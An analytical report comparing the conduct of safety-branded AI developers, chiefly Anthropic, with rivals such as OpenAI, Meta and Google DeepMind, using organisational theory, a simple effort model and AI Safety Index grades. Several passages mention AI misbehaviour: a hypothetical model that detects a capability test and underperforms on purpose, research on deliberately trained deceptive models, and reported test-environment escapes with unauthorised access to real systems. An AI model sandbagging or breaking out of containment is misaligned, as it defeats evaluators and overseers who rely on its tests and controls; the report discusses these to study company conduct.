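# Uneven effects of safety missions on the conduct of AI developers

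## The claim, the companies and the conduct to be compared

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cite the dangers of AI as a reason for building them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls itself an AI safety and research company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with a pledge to benefit humanity. Other companies at or near the same level, such as Meta and Alibaba, make no comparable claim about why they exist. Governments must decide how far to rely on voluntary promises, and some people choose an employer, supplier or investment partly on a company's stated purpose. Both have reason to ask whether companies that state such a purpose behave differently from those that do not.

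A *frontier developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. A *safety-branded developer* is a frontier developer that says reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason it exists. A company meets this definition by what it says about itself, whether or not the statement is sincere or has any effect.

The hypothesis to test is that a safety mission affects some kinds of conduct more than others. Safety-branded developers would do better than their rivals on safety research, on disclosing the results of their evaluations, and on safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They would look ordinary on release pace, lobbying, military and state contracts, and capital raising. Nobody has established this. The hypothesis could prove wrong if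 Anthropic's research or disclosure turned out to be unremarkable for a company of its kind, or if its contracts and lobbying turned out to be unusual.

Much of what makes the idea plausible is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a nonprofit concerned with AI risk collects grades from outside experts. The index ranks Anthropic first overall and first in five of six domains. The same edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military applications and weakened or voided their pause pledges, which are promises to stop training or deployment if safeguards fall short. These findings fit the hypothesis only loosely, because OpenAI leads on risk assessment, where a safety mission should make a difference, and pause pledges are part of safety frameworks, where Anthropic is supposed to stand out.

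### The developers

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which a group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced as a nonprofit research company in December 2015. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without any need to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The founders mentioned in half a sentence how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but they emphasized broad benefit and open publication. They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced at the time in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. By 2026, the copy on OpenAI's own site lacked the word "safely".

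A single word is weak evidence, but OpenAI's tax returns provide a longer record. American nonprofits describe their mission in a tax return every year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's statements from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 the organisation wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2021 it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added that AI should benefit humanity "safely". The 2024 return cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

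OpenAI's firmest safety language is in its 2018 Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and committed OpenAI to the research required to make AGI safe. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The principles in its 2026 policy agenda have a different emphasis. They include democratisation, empowerment and universal prosperity, and new risks are covered under resilience (OpenAI, 2026). Altman (2026) introduced these principles in *Our principles*, an essay that first discusses who will hold power, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* described the result as a shift of focus from the Charter. OpenAI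 is therefore a partial case, because the wording of its earlier safety mission changed while the company grew enormously, and either the new wording or the growth could explain a change in its conduct over those years.

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, when a group of OpenAI's researchers and managers left to start it. When it announced its first large investment, $124 million, the company said it was working to make AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust (Anthropic, 2021). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy. The company therefore planned from the start to build and deploy more capable models.

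Anthropic's legal purpose is vaguer than its reputation. Willison (2026) also found the wording in the company's 2021 incorporation papers, which was to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. In the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, the last part has become "the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version mentions danger. Anthropic counts as a safety-branded developer because of how it describes itself elsewhere, above all in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it matched the definition almost word for word by writing that "a major reason Anthropic exists" is the need for safety research on frontier systems.

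Readers of Anthropic's 2026 filing disagree about how much of its safety mission remains in what it tells investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual in a share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the company, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found its treatment of existential risk brief. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic wanted credit for a large mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

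Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and its founders spoke about the risks of advanced AI early on. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI teams in 2023. It is hard to classify because it is part of a much larger company with an advertising business, and Google largely makes the choices about lobbying, government sales and finance. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has the purest safety brand. It is named after its purpose, and at its launch it announced a safe superintelligence as its only product. It therefore has few releases, customers or published tests to compare, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade it.

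The comparison firms, which make no such claim about why they exist, are Meta, the owner of Facebook; xAI, which Musk started in 2023; Mistral, in Paris; and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, whose cloud division makes the Qwen models. They vary in their approach to safety. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a fuller safety framework than before, finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

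Anthropic is the only undisputed case of a safety mission among the large developers, so most of the comparisons that follow are between one firm and a few others. No statistical method can separate the effect of a mission from the effects of everything else peculiar to a single company. At most, these comparisons can show whether Anthropic differs, in what ways, and whether a more ordinary cause would explain the difference just as well.

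### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

A company that thinks AI might be catastrophic needs to explain why it builds the most powerful AI it can. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

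The most developed part of the case concerns research. In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs large models:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and would be hard to study without them.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise training against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question.
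- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models do prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

These reasons support access to frontier models more clearly than they support building them, since outside researchers could in principle study models built by others. Anthropic answered that, besides doing research, an organisation must know how to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. The research argument is also weaker for the parts of Anthropic's agenda that do not depend on scale. In the same essay, the company proposed to study deception by deliberately training deceptive models that are too small to be dangerous, and it reported progress in reverse-engineering small language models.

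Another part of the case is that a company can lead by example. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a statement of its purpose and values, Anthropic describes a "race to the top" in which developers have to compete on safety and security, and says it wants to set the bar for the industry. This only works if Anthropic is a serious competitor, because rivals have no reason to match a company that isn't taking their customers or staff. Anthropic adds that "the market agrees" about reliable systems. If so, the mission is a weaker explanation for careful conduct, because a firm without one would have the same commercial reason to be careful.

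The remaining part of the claim concerns influence. According to Askell and colleagues, commercial success is central to the mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. In 2023 Anthropic had said that if AI safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Governments are more likely to listen to such a warning from a company that leads the field and stands to lose money by giving it.

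OpenAI had made a large part of this argument before Anthropic existed. Its 2018 Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of capabilities, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". When OpenAI later set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn, it said the mission would require billions of dollars for computing and staff. Both companies have thus reasoned from a safety mission to the need for frontier models, and from there to the need for outside capital.

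The weakest point is the word "regardless". Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, the 2020 model that Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model, and had helped to show that models improve predictably with scale. Critics argue that this work drew other companies in, so the founders can't treat the pace of progress as something they merely had to respond to. Anthropic concedes part of this. It wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and Askell and colleagues accept that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

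Anyone who accepts the case also has to accept much conduct that looks ordinary. Frontier models cost so much that only investors and customers can supply the money. Anthropic followed its first $124 million with a second round of $580 million, and by October 2026 Mowshowitz put the total raised at $141 billion and commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. To earn revenue, the company has to release competitive products fairly regularly, and to influence governments, it has to lobby. A company with a safety mission would therefore do these things, but so would a company without one, so they are not evidence for or against Anthropic's mission. The useful evidence is how Anthropic does them: which bills it supports, what control it gives to investors, and how long it tests a model before selling it.

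Selling to a defence ministry may bring influence, but the argument about research, example and policy does not call for military work. The argument gives reasons both for and against releasing models quickly, since falling behind defeats the purpose and racing ahead adds to the danger. Mowshowitz interprets the 2026 filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and regards slowing as something for the whole industry to do. That position follows from the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway, but a company with no safety mission would also prefer it.

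### Core strategy and peripheral practice

*Core strategy* means decisions about what to build, when to release it, whom to sell it to and how to fund it. Anthropic, for example, says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company presumably gave up an early start with customers.

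*Peripheral practice* is activity that a company can add or drop without changing its core strategy. For example, Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, which helps outsiders understand the product. Anthropic could stop publishing them and still sell the same models to the same customers. Peripheral practices can be valuable, but a company gives up little to maintain them, so they are weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice for its mission.

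The table gives one measure for each *dimension of conduct*, a kind of company behaviour that can be compared across developers. A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A *red line* is a use that a developer refuses to allow whatever the customer offers.

| Dimension of conduct | Observable measure | Core or peripheral |
|---|---|---|
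| Safety research | Safety papers per year, relative to the size of the company | Mostly peripheral |
| Published frameworks | Share of a framework's promises that survive in later versions | Peripheral, unless a pause pledge binds |
| Disclosure of evaluations | Share of flagship models with a system card on the day of release | Peripheral |
| Release pace | Months between flagship models | Core |
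| Lobbying | Position on each major AI safety bill | In between |
| Military and state contracts | Red lines that remain in signed contracts | Core |
| Capital raising | Outside money raised per year | Core |

The hypothesis is that the mission mostly affects peripheral practices, but two rows, safety frameworks and lobbying, are hard to classify as either peripheral or core. If a company kept a pledge to pause, the pledge would override its release schedule, which would make the safety framework part of core strategy. A company could stop lobbying and still build and sell the same models, but the laws it helps to pass or defeat may later determine what it has to do before a release.

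A difference in any row could also have causes other than the mission. The companies differ in size, business model and jurisdiction, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. The companies also have different investors. Anthropic's earliest backers included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who had long funded work on AI risk and may have wanted safety research from the company regardless of its stated mission.

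## Why a mission might change some conduct and not the rest

Since at least the 1970s, sociologists and management researchers have studied the gap between what organisations say and what they do, mostly in schools, hospitals and ordinary companies. Their work gives several reasons to expect uneven conduct from an AI developer, even if all its staff are sincere.

### Formal structure and the technical core

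Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal rules and departments kept spreading when researchers kept finding that organisations broke their own rules and inspected their own work only vaguely. They argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money, staff and protection from blame, whether or not the structures improve the work. In one of their examples, a company needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, and No Smoking signs serve that purpose "regardless of their enforcement".

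General rules often get in the way of particular jobs. An organisation would lose efficiency if it enforced all its rules and legitimacy if it dropped them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid this choice by *decoupling*, which means letting what they do differ from what they formally adopt. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, for instance, define their job as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

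An AI developer may publish a safety framework because governments, customers and prospective staff expect one, and it can do so without changing how it trains models. If frameworks spread for this reason, published policies would become more alike across the industry while practices remained diverse, and rivals would catch up with a safety-branded developer's published policies. Developers would also avoid outside inspection, because it can expose the gap between policy and practice. A company that lets outsiders test its models and publish bad results goes against this prediction.

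Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling depended on good faith, not fraud, because committed staff work informally to make up for rules that don't fit. Employees' sincerity is therefore not evidence against decoupling.

The theory applies best to organisations whose output is hard to judge, such as schools, and less well to manufacturers whose customers can inspect the goods. An AI developer has both kinds of output. Customers can compare models on price, speed and test scores soon after a release, but nobody can readily tell whether a company has made a catastrophe less likely. One would therefore expect tighter control over capability and revenue than over safety.

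According to *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999), James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that a complex organisation tries to keep uncertainty out of its technical core, the part that does its main productive work. Other units surround the core and absorb shocks, much as a warehouse of spare materials keeps an assembly line running when deliveries are late. For an AI developer, the core is the training and serving of models. Policy and communications staff deal with regulators, journalists and critics, which leaves the engineers free to continue. On this account, a mission would show most clearly in the outer units, because their job is to respond to what outsiders want.

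Thompson's theory fits AI developers imperfectly. It concerns uncertainty rather than moral demands. Some safety work also happens inside the core, because the methods that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests also help make it a usable product. A safety team with real power to stop a release would create uncertainty for the core rather than buffer it.

James D. Thompson proposed that organisations emphasise scoring well on the criteria most visible to the outsiders who matter to them. He also proposed that when they cannot improve on everything, they hold some things constant and improve what interests the people they depend on most (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). A frontier developer depends on investors, suppliers of computing, large customers and a small pool of researchers, so it should improve the conduct those groups pay attention to. A published safety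 ranking adds another visible score for it to improve.

Even a proven gap between a company's policy and its practice reveals little about motive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that, under identical pressures, companies departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A fast-growing AI company that misses a promised test could as easily be confused as cynical.

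### Kept promises that miss their purpose

A company can also keep all its promises without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual idea of decoupling, as a gap between policy and practice, had obscured a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. They connected this second gap with growing pressure for accountability, which pushes organisations to follow their policies even when nobody knows whether doing so achieves their goals.

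Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Skipping the test would leave a gap between policy and practice, which the developer could close by running the test every time and publishing the results. But if the model can detect the test and deliberately underperform on it, the developer can keep its promise and still publish results that don't make anyone safer.

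Bromley and Powell expected three consequences when organisations monitor activities whose effects are unclear: more complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources diverted from core goals. A safety framework could have all three effects. The company revises it every year and hires people to document compliance, some of whom might otherwise have worked on the underlying problem. Stricter rules can make matters worse, because staff who must follow them exactly are less free to change a test that is no longer informative.

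In a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. If Hubinger is right, high marks for research and disclosure measure effort, which may or may not make AI safe.

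Management researchers draw a distinction similar to the one between core strategy and peripheral practice. Aguinis and Glavas (2013), in *Embedded Versus Peripheral Corporate Social Responsibility*, call a company's social responsibility *embedded* when it draws on what the company does best and is part of both its strategy and its daily routines, and *peripheral* otherwise. Motion detectors that switch off office lights are peripheral because they are part of daily routine but not of strategy. The pet retailer Petco's foundation has found homes for millions of animals and brought the shops new customers, but it is also peripheral because it is a separate body and the retailer's daily work goes on without it. Aguinis and Glavas's examples of embedded responsibility include General Electric, which made products such as wind turbines and efficient lighting a major line of business and planned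 to grow that line twice as fast as the company's total revenue.

By this standard, a developer embeds safety if the people who train its models use safety methods every day and safety also influences which models it builds and sells. A research team whose papers never change a product is peripheral, even if the papers are good.

Aguinis and Glavas separated where an activity sits in a company from why the company does it, so peripheral work can be entirely genuine. They added that any organisation can take up peripheral activities, whereas embedded ones depend on a company's particular strengths. A rival with no safety mission could therefore copy Anthropic's publications policy more easily than a way of building models that included safety from the start. *On the Positives of Peripheral Corporate Social Responsibility* (2013), a reply to their article, accepted the distinction but argued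 that they had overlooked benefits of peripheral work. AI safety research is a good example, because a published method can help engineers at other companies even if the company that developed it never uses it.

### A small model of effort

Some simple algebra shows how one motive can produce uneven conduct. Suppose that a company chooses a level of safety effort, x, separately for each dimension of conduct, and that it maximises

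w·v·x − ½·c·x²

Here w is the weight the company gives to its mission, v is the safety value of each unit of effort, and c determines how costly effort is. The benefit rises in proportion to effort. The cost rises with the square of effort, so each extra unit costs more than the one before: a week's delay to a release may lose a few sales, while the tenth week may lose customers for good. One more unit of effort brings a benefit of w·v and costs c·x. The company stops where the two are equal, which gives

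x = w·v/c

For example, a company might have w = 1 and two activities of equal safety value, with v = 1 for both. If a safety framework has a cost of 1 and delaying a release has a cost of 10, the company chooses an effort of 1 for the framework and 0.1 for the delay. It puts ten times as much effort into the framework, even though it cares equally about safety in both cases and believes that a unit of delay would do as much good.

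Doubling the weight a company gives its mission doubles both efforts, to 2 and 0.2, so the ratio stays at ten to one. One therefore cannot tell how much a company cares about its mission from how uneven its efforts are.

A comparison between companies is more informative. A rival with the same costs and a mission weight of 0.2 will put 0.2 into its framework and 0.02 into delay. The safety-branded company does five times as much on both, but the difference is 0.8 on frameworks and only 0.08 on delay. If outsiders can measure effort only to within 0.1, they will see the difference on frameworks but conclude that the companies behave alike on release pace. A mission that affected all conduct in the same proportion could therefore appear to affect only the conduct that costs least.

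These figures depend on both activities having equal safety value. If a unit of delay did ten times as much good as a unit of work on the framework, v would be 10 for delay, and the company would choose an effort of 1 for both. Many disputes about Anthropic are about how much good delay does. People will find an effort of 0.1 damning if they think slowing down is by far the most useful thing a developer can do, but not if they think a single company's delay achieves little.

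Now suppose the company has no mission, so w is zero, but customers, regulators or job applicants reward visible effort at a rate r. The company maximises r·x − ½·c·x² and chooses x = r/c. With r = 1, it puts 1 into the framework and 0.1 into delay, exactly as the sincere company did. Most companies presumably have both motives, so x = (w·v + r)/c. An outsider who knew the costs could work out the sum of the two motives from the company's record, but not how much of it came from the mission.

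### Five explanations

Several different companies could therefore lie behind a record of strong safety research, frameworks and disclosure combined with ordinary commercial conduct.

The most cynical possibility is that the mission has almost no influence and companies do safety work to win approval. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that sceptics see even the companies' warnings about human extinction as a way to make their products seem all-powerful.

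Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, blames competition instead. In a 2026 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that companies race even when people of goodwill lead them, because any company that doesn't do the same as the others will disappear. He proposed democratic rules that apply to every company. In the model, competition raises the cost of delay, and a common rule would lower it. If the cost fell from 10 to 2, a sincere company would raise its effort on delay from 0.1 to 0.5. It should therefore welcome rules that bind everyone and, once they are in place, slow down by more than a rival would.

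Anthropic says its mission requires a place at the frontier. If so, delay can reduce safety as well as revenue, because a company that falls behind loses influence and access to the most capable models. If a month's delay did one unit of good directly and one unit of harm through lost influence, the net good, v, would be zero, and the company would choose no delay however much it cared about safety. A company that hurries only because of competition would slow down once it had a comfortable lead, but one that values its lead for the influence it brings has a reason to extend it. Anthropic's account is hard to refute, since almost any commercial success can count as serving the mission.

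Safety may also be a selling point. Businesses will pay for models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. Some critics of the industry argue that frontier models need so much money that investors and suppliers of computing will support only companies that maximise profit. On this view, those companies do useful technical safety research because predictable models are better products, and they resist outside constraints because constraints cost money. If the critics are right, even a company with no mission would do good research and lobby in its own interest. Its safety work could be real rather than window dressing, but would tend to concentrate on faults that customers notice and neglect dangers that fall on everyone else. Rivals with similar customers would probably match that work before long.

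Finally, the pattern could be an artefact of measurement. Papers, frameworks and system cards are public and easy to count, but a contract that a company quietly refused or a model that it held back without an announcement leaves no public record. News coverage of fundraising reports the amount raised, though a mission might affect the terms instead. If measurement is the cause, differences in research and disclosure should shrink when experts judge quality instead of quantity, and differences in core strategy should emerge when internal records become public.

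The explanations come apart most clearly when safety is expensive, when nobody would reward it, and when its cost rises.

| Explanation | Costly choices | Conduct no one rewards | Behaviour when costs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window dressing | Rare and well publicised | Little or no effort | Keeps the document, drops the practice |
| Sincere mission limited by competition | Some, but small where rivals would gain | Some effort | Cuts back, then recovers if rivals face the same rules |
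| Mission that requires the frontier | Pays for safety work but not for falling behind | Some effort | Protects its position before its promises |
| Safety as a selling point | As many as customers will pay for | Little or no effort | Follows what customers want |
| Artefact of measurement | More than outsiders have counted | More than outsiders have seen | No particular prediction |

A costly choice is evidence of a mission's influence only if outsiders can put an upper limit on the company's reward for it. In the model, a company that puts an effort of 1 into something with a cost of 10 must have motives that add up to 10. If the good publicity could plausibly be worth at most 2, the mission must account for at least 8, but if the publicity could be worth 10, the choice shows nothing about the mission. Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep its first Claude model for research is ambiguous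 in this way, because the company has since cited it to its own credit.

In theory, conduct that earns no reward is a cleaner test of sincerity, because when the reward r is zero, only the sincere company makes any effort. But outsiders can reward whatever they can see, so the evidence has to come from leaks, lawsuits and former employees.

Critics reported that Anthropic had offered departing staff severance agreements that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing the ban, and that it addressed the matter in 2024 only after similar agreements had caused an outcry at OpenAI. A company doesn't need to silence former employees to compete or stay at the frontier, so the episode is harder for a defender of the mission to explain than a fast release would be, although severance terms are a small part of what a company does.

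When costs rise, an abandoned promise does not prove that the company never meant it, though people often treat it as proof. In the model, if the cost of a framework rises from 1 to 4, a sincere company and an indifferent one both cut their effort from 1 to 0.25. It is more revealing when a company keeps its effort at 1, because that would require either motives four times as strong as before or a rule that the company follows whatever the cost. The model leaves out such rules, but a company that kept a red line despite losing a large customer would be giving evidence of one.

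### Critics and defenders of Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears about AI. Some blame the AI race on its founders' work on GPT-3. They argue that others might not have scaled up language models as soon, since Google's leaders and Chinese investors committed large sums to them only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In their view, the founders used safety to justify speeding up AI, and nothing Anthropic has done since could make up for it.

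This is a strong objection to the claim that powerful AI was coming regardless, but it is less useful for judging what the mission does now. The critics set aside Anthropic's technical research as too slight to matter, so their argument cannot show whether the company does more of it than its rivals. OpenAI also released ChatGPT, the turning point in their account, nearly two years after Anthropic's founders had left.

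Other critics focus on promises. After talking with Amodei, some early supporters believed that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not release any that pushed the frontier forward. It later released such models, and some employees have since said that the earlier policy was a priority at the time and not a commitment. The critics also allege that Anthropic weakened its safety framework and lobbied against strong laws. They argue that its positions have kept shifting toward OpenAI's, and that employees should treat it as an ordinary company racing to build more capable AI.

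A consistent drift of that kind is good evidence that the mission does not override commercial pressure. It doesn't show that the mission is a pretence, because a sincere company under competitive pressure would also start by dropping the promises that most hurt its business. Critics also object that Anthropic never specified what evidence would lead it to act on its 2023 pledge to raise the alarm. This complaint is smaller but may be a better test of sincerity. Naming that evidence would make the pledge far more useful and would barely constrain the company until the evidence arrived, so a sincere company should be quick to do it.

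The replies have come mainly from individuals. An employee who joined in 2021 strongly disagreed with the criticism, saying that it was one-sided and that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee said they would otherwise have resigned and spoken out years ago. They had written down events that would be grounds for leaving, including a severe or wilful breach of the safety framework, and the abolition of the trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board if nothing good replaced it. Conditions written in advance are worth more than general assurances, but the employee kept the full list private and relied partly on information that outsiders can't check.

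A commentator then objected that the trust's legal power to appoint directors means little if the trustees defer to management in practice. The employee replied that formal control is different from influence, and that the trust was meant as a backstop, not to run the company day to day. Their disagreement concerns decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, or whether a formal structure governs what happens. Only a serious conflict between the trustees and management is likely to settle it.

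An early investor defended funding Anthropic by saying that its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. That may well be true, but Anthropic's case for building frontier models takes the same form and has the same weakness. Each participant can say that someone else would have acted, even though the outcome depends on all of them.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in early 2026 over ethical concerns. Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* reported that his farewell letter also thanked the company for the chance to advance AI safety. Jacob Coxon's departure that September drew much more attention. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

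Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race to get there first, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. He describes a mission that affects beliefs much more than strategy, and he has no evident wish to flatter the company.

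In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had also worked there for only four months, which limits how much he can have seen. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared pressure to race would lead people to cut corners in the future. His testimony therefore slightly favours Anthropic on the question of present conduct, although many reports of his resignation presented him as a whistleblower.

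Two current employees then agreed with much of what he had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Statements like these make it less likely that the concern for safety is only for show, at least among the staff. But a company could still have sincere people doing its safety work while other considerations determine its strategy.

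Employees outside Anthropic share this concern. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. If worried staff were enough to change a company's strategy, we would expect all these companies to have changed theirs.

Such resignations might be a particular problem for a company with a mission. Aguinis and Glavas argued that when a company presents itself as responsible but an employee's job has nothing to do with that responsibility, the employee may see hypocrisy and identify less with the company. Coxon worked on how to train models, not on safety, so a rival that had never claimed a higher purpose would have disappointed him less.

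Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's accusations. Anthropic had by then announced steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, as Huamani noted. Executives of both companies have also argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better, though they concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model doesn't. But a promise to put safety before speed makes sense only if the two sometimes conflict. If there were no conflict, a safety mission would never require a sacrifice, and looking for sacrifices would be pointless.

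The companies' actions that summer were more informative than their arguments. Models from both had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some of their work to investigate, presumably at some sacrifice. Because the safety-branded developer and its rival responded in much the same way, the pauses are better evidence of how a frightening incident affects a company than of how a mission does. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on 28 August. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company, which is close to Bengio's remedy.

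In October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. His earlier remarks on competition suggest one argument for leaving. If rivals determine how fast a company moves, a conscientious employee can do little about its core strategy and may only make it more competitive. The argument is weaker for people who do safety research or testing, because those are the activities a mission most plausibly affects.

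The result also depends on why the company makes its safety effort. If the mission's influence comes largely from the people who work there, a mass departure would reduce it, and research and disclosure would lose the most because most of the effort goes there. If management makes the effort mainly to attract and keep safety-minded researchers, a credible threat to leave could win more from management than leaving would, because the company would have less reason to please them once they had gone.

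## Expert grades by domain in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of how frontier developers behave. The Future of Life Institute has published it four times since 2024, and in early December 2026 still listed the Summer 2026 edition, from July, as current. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similarly named index on 1 December, but that index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, not what companies do.

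For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, well before Coxon's resignation. It used system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards, and grouped the indicators into six domains. Seven reviewers, most of them academics in machine learning or AI governance, then graded each company in the domains they knew best. The reviewers had a written scale for each domain but no fixed weights, so each decided how much each indicator mattered. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

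Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The widest gap is between the top three, which average 2.32, and the other six, which average 0.75. Anthropic is only about 0.5 points ahead of the average of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The founders of all three leading companies talked about the risks of AI early on, so the wider gap might reflect a concern with safety that has outlasted changes in how the companies describe themselves. Money alone does not explain the gap, since Meta and Alibaba are rich but have much lower grades. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind are fairer comparisons for Anthropic, because they build models of similar capability and face similar competition.

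### Anthropic's lead by domain

The six domains cover the following conduct:

- Risk assessment: tests of current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the quality of the published policy.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
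- Governance and accountability: legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, public warnings and positions on regulation.

The scorecard gives a letter grade for each domain, which can be converted back into points. In governance, for example, Anthropic's B is worth 3.0, OpenAI's C is worth 2.0 and Google DeepMind's C- is worth 1.7. The two rivals average 1.85, so Anthropic leads by 1.15. The last column repeats the calculation for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

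| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic's lead, Summer 2026 | Anthropic's lead, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | 0.55 | 0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | 0.15 | 0 |
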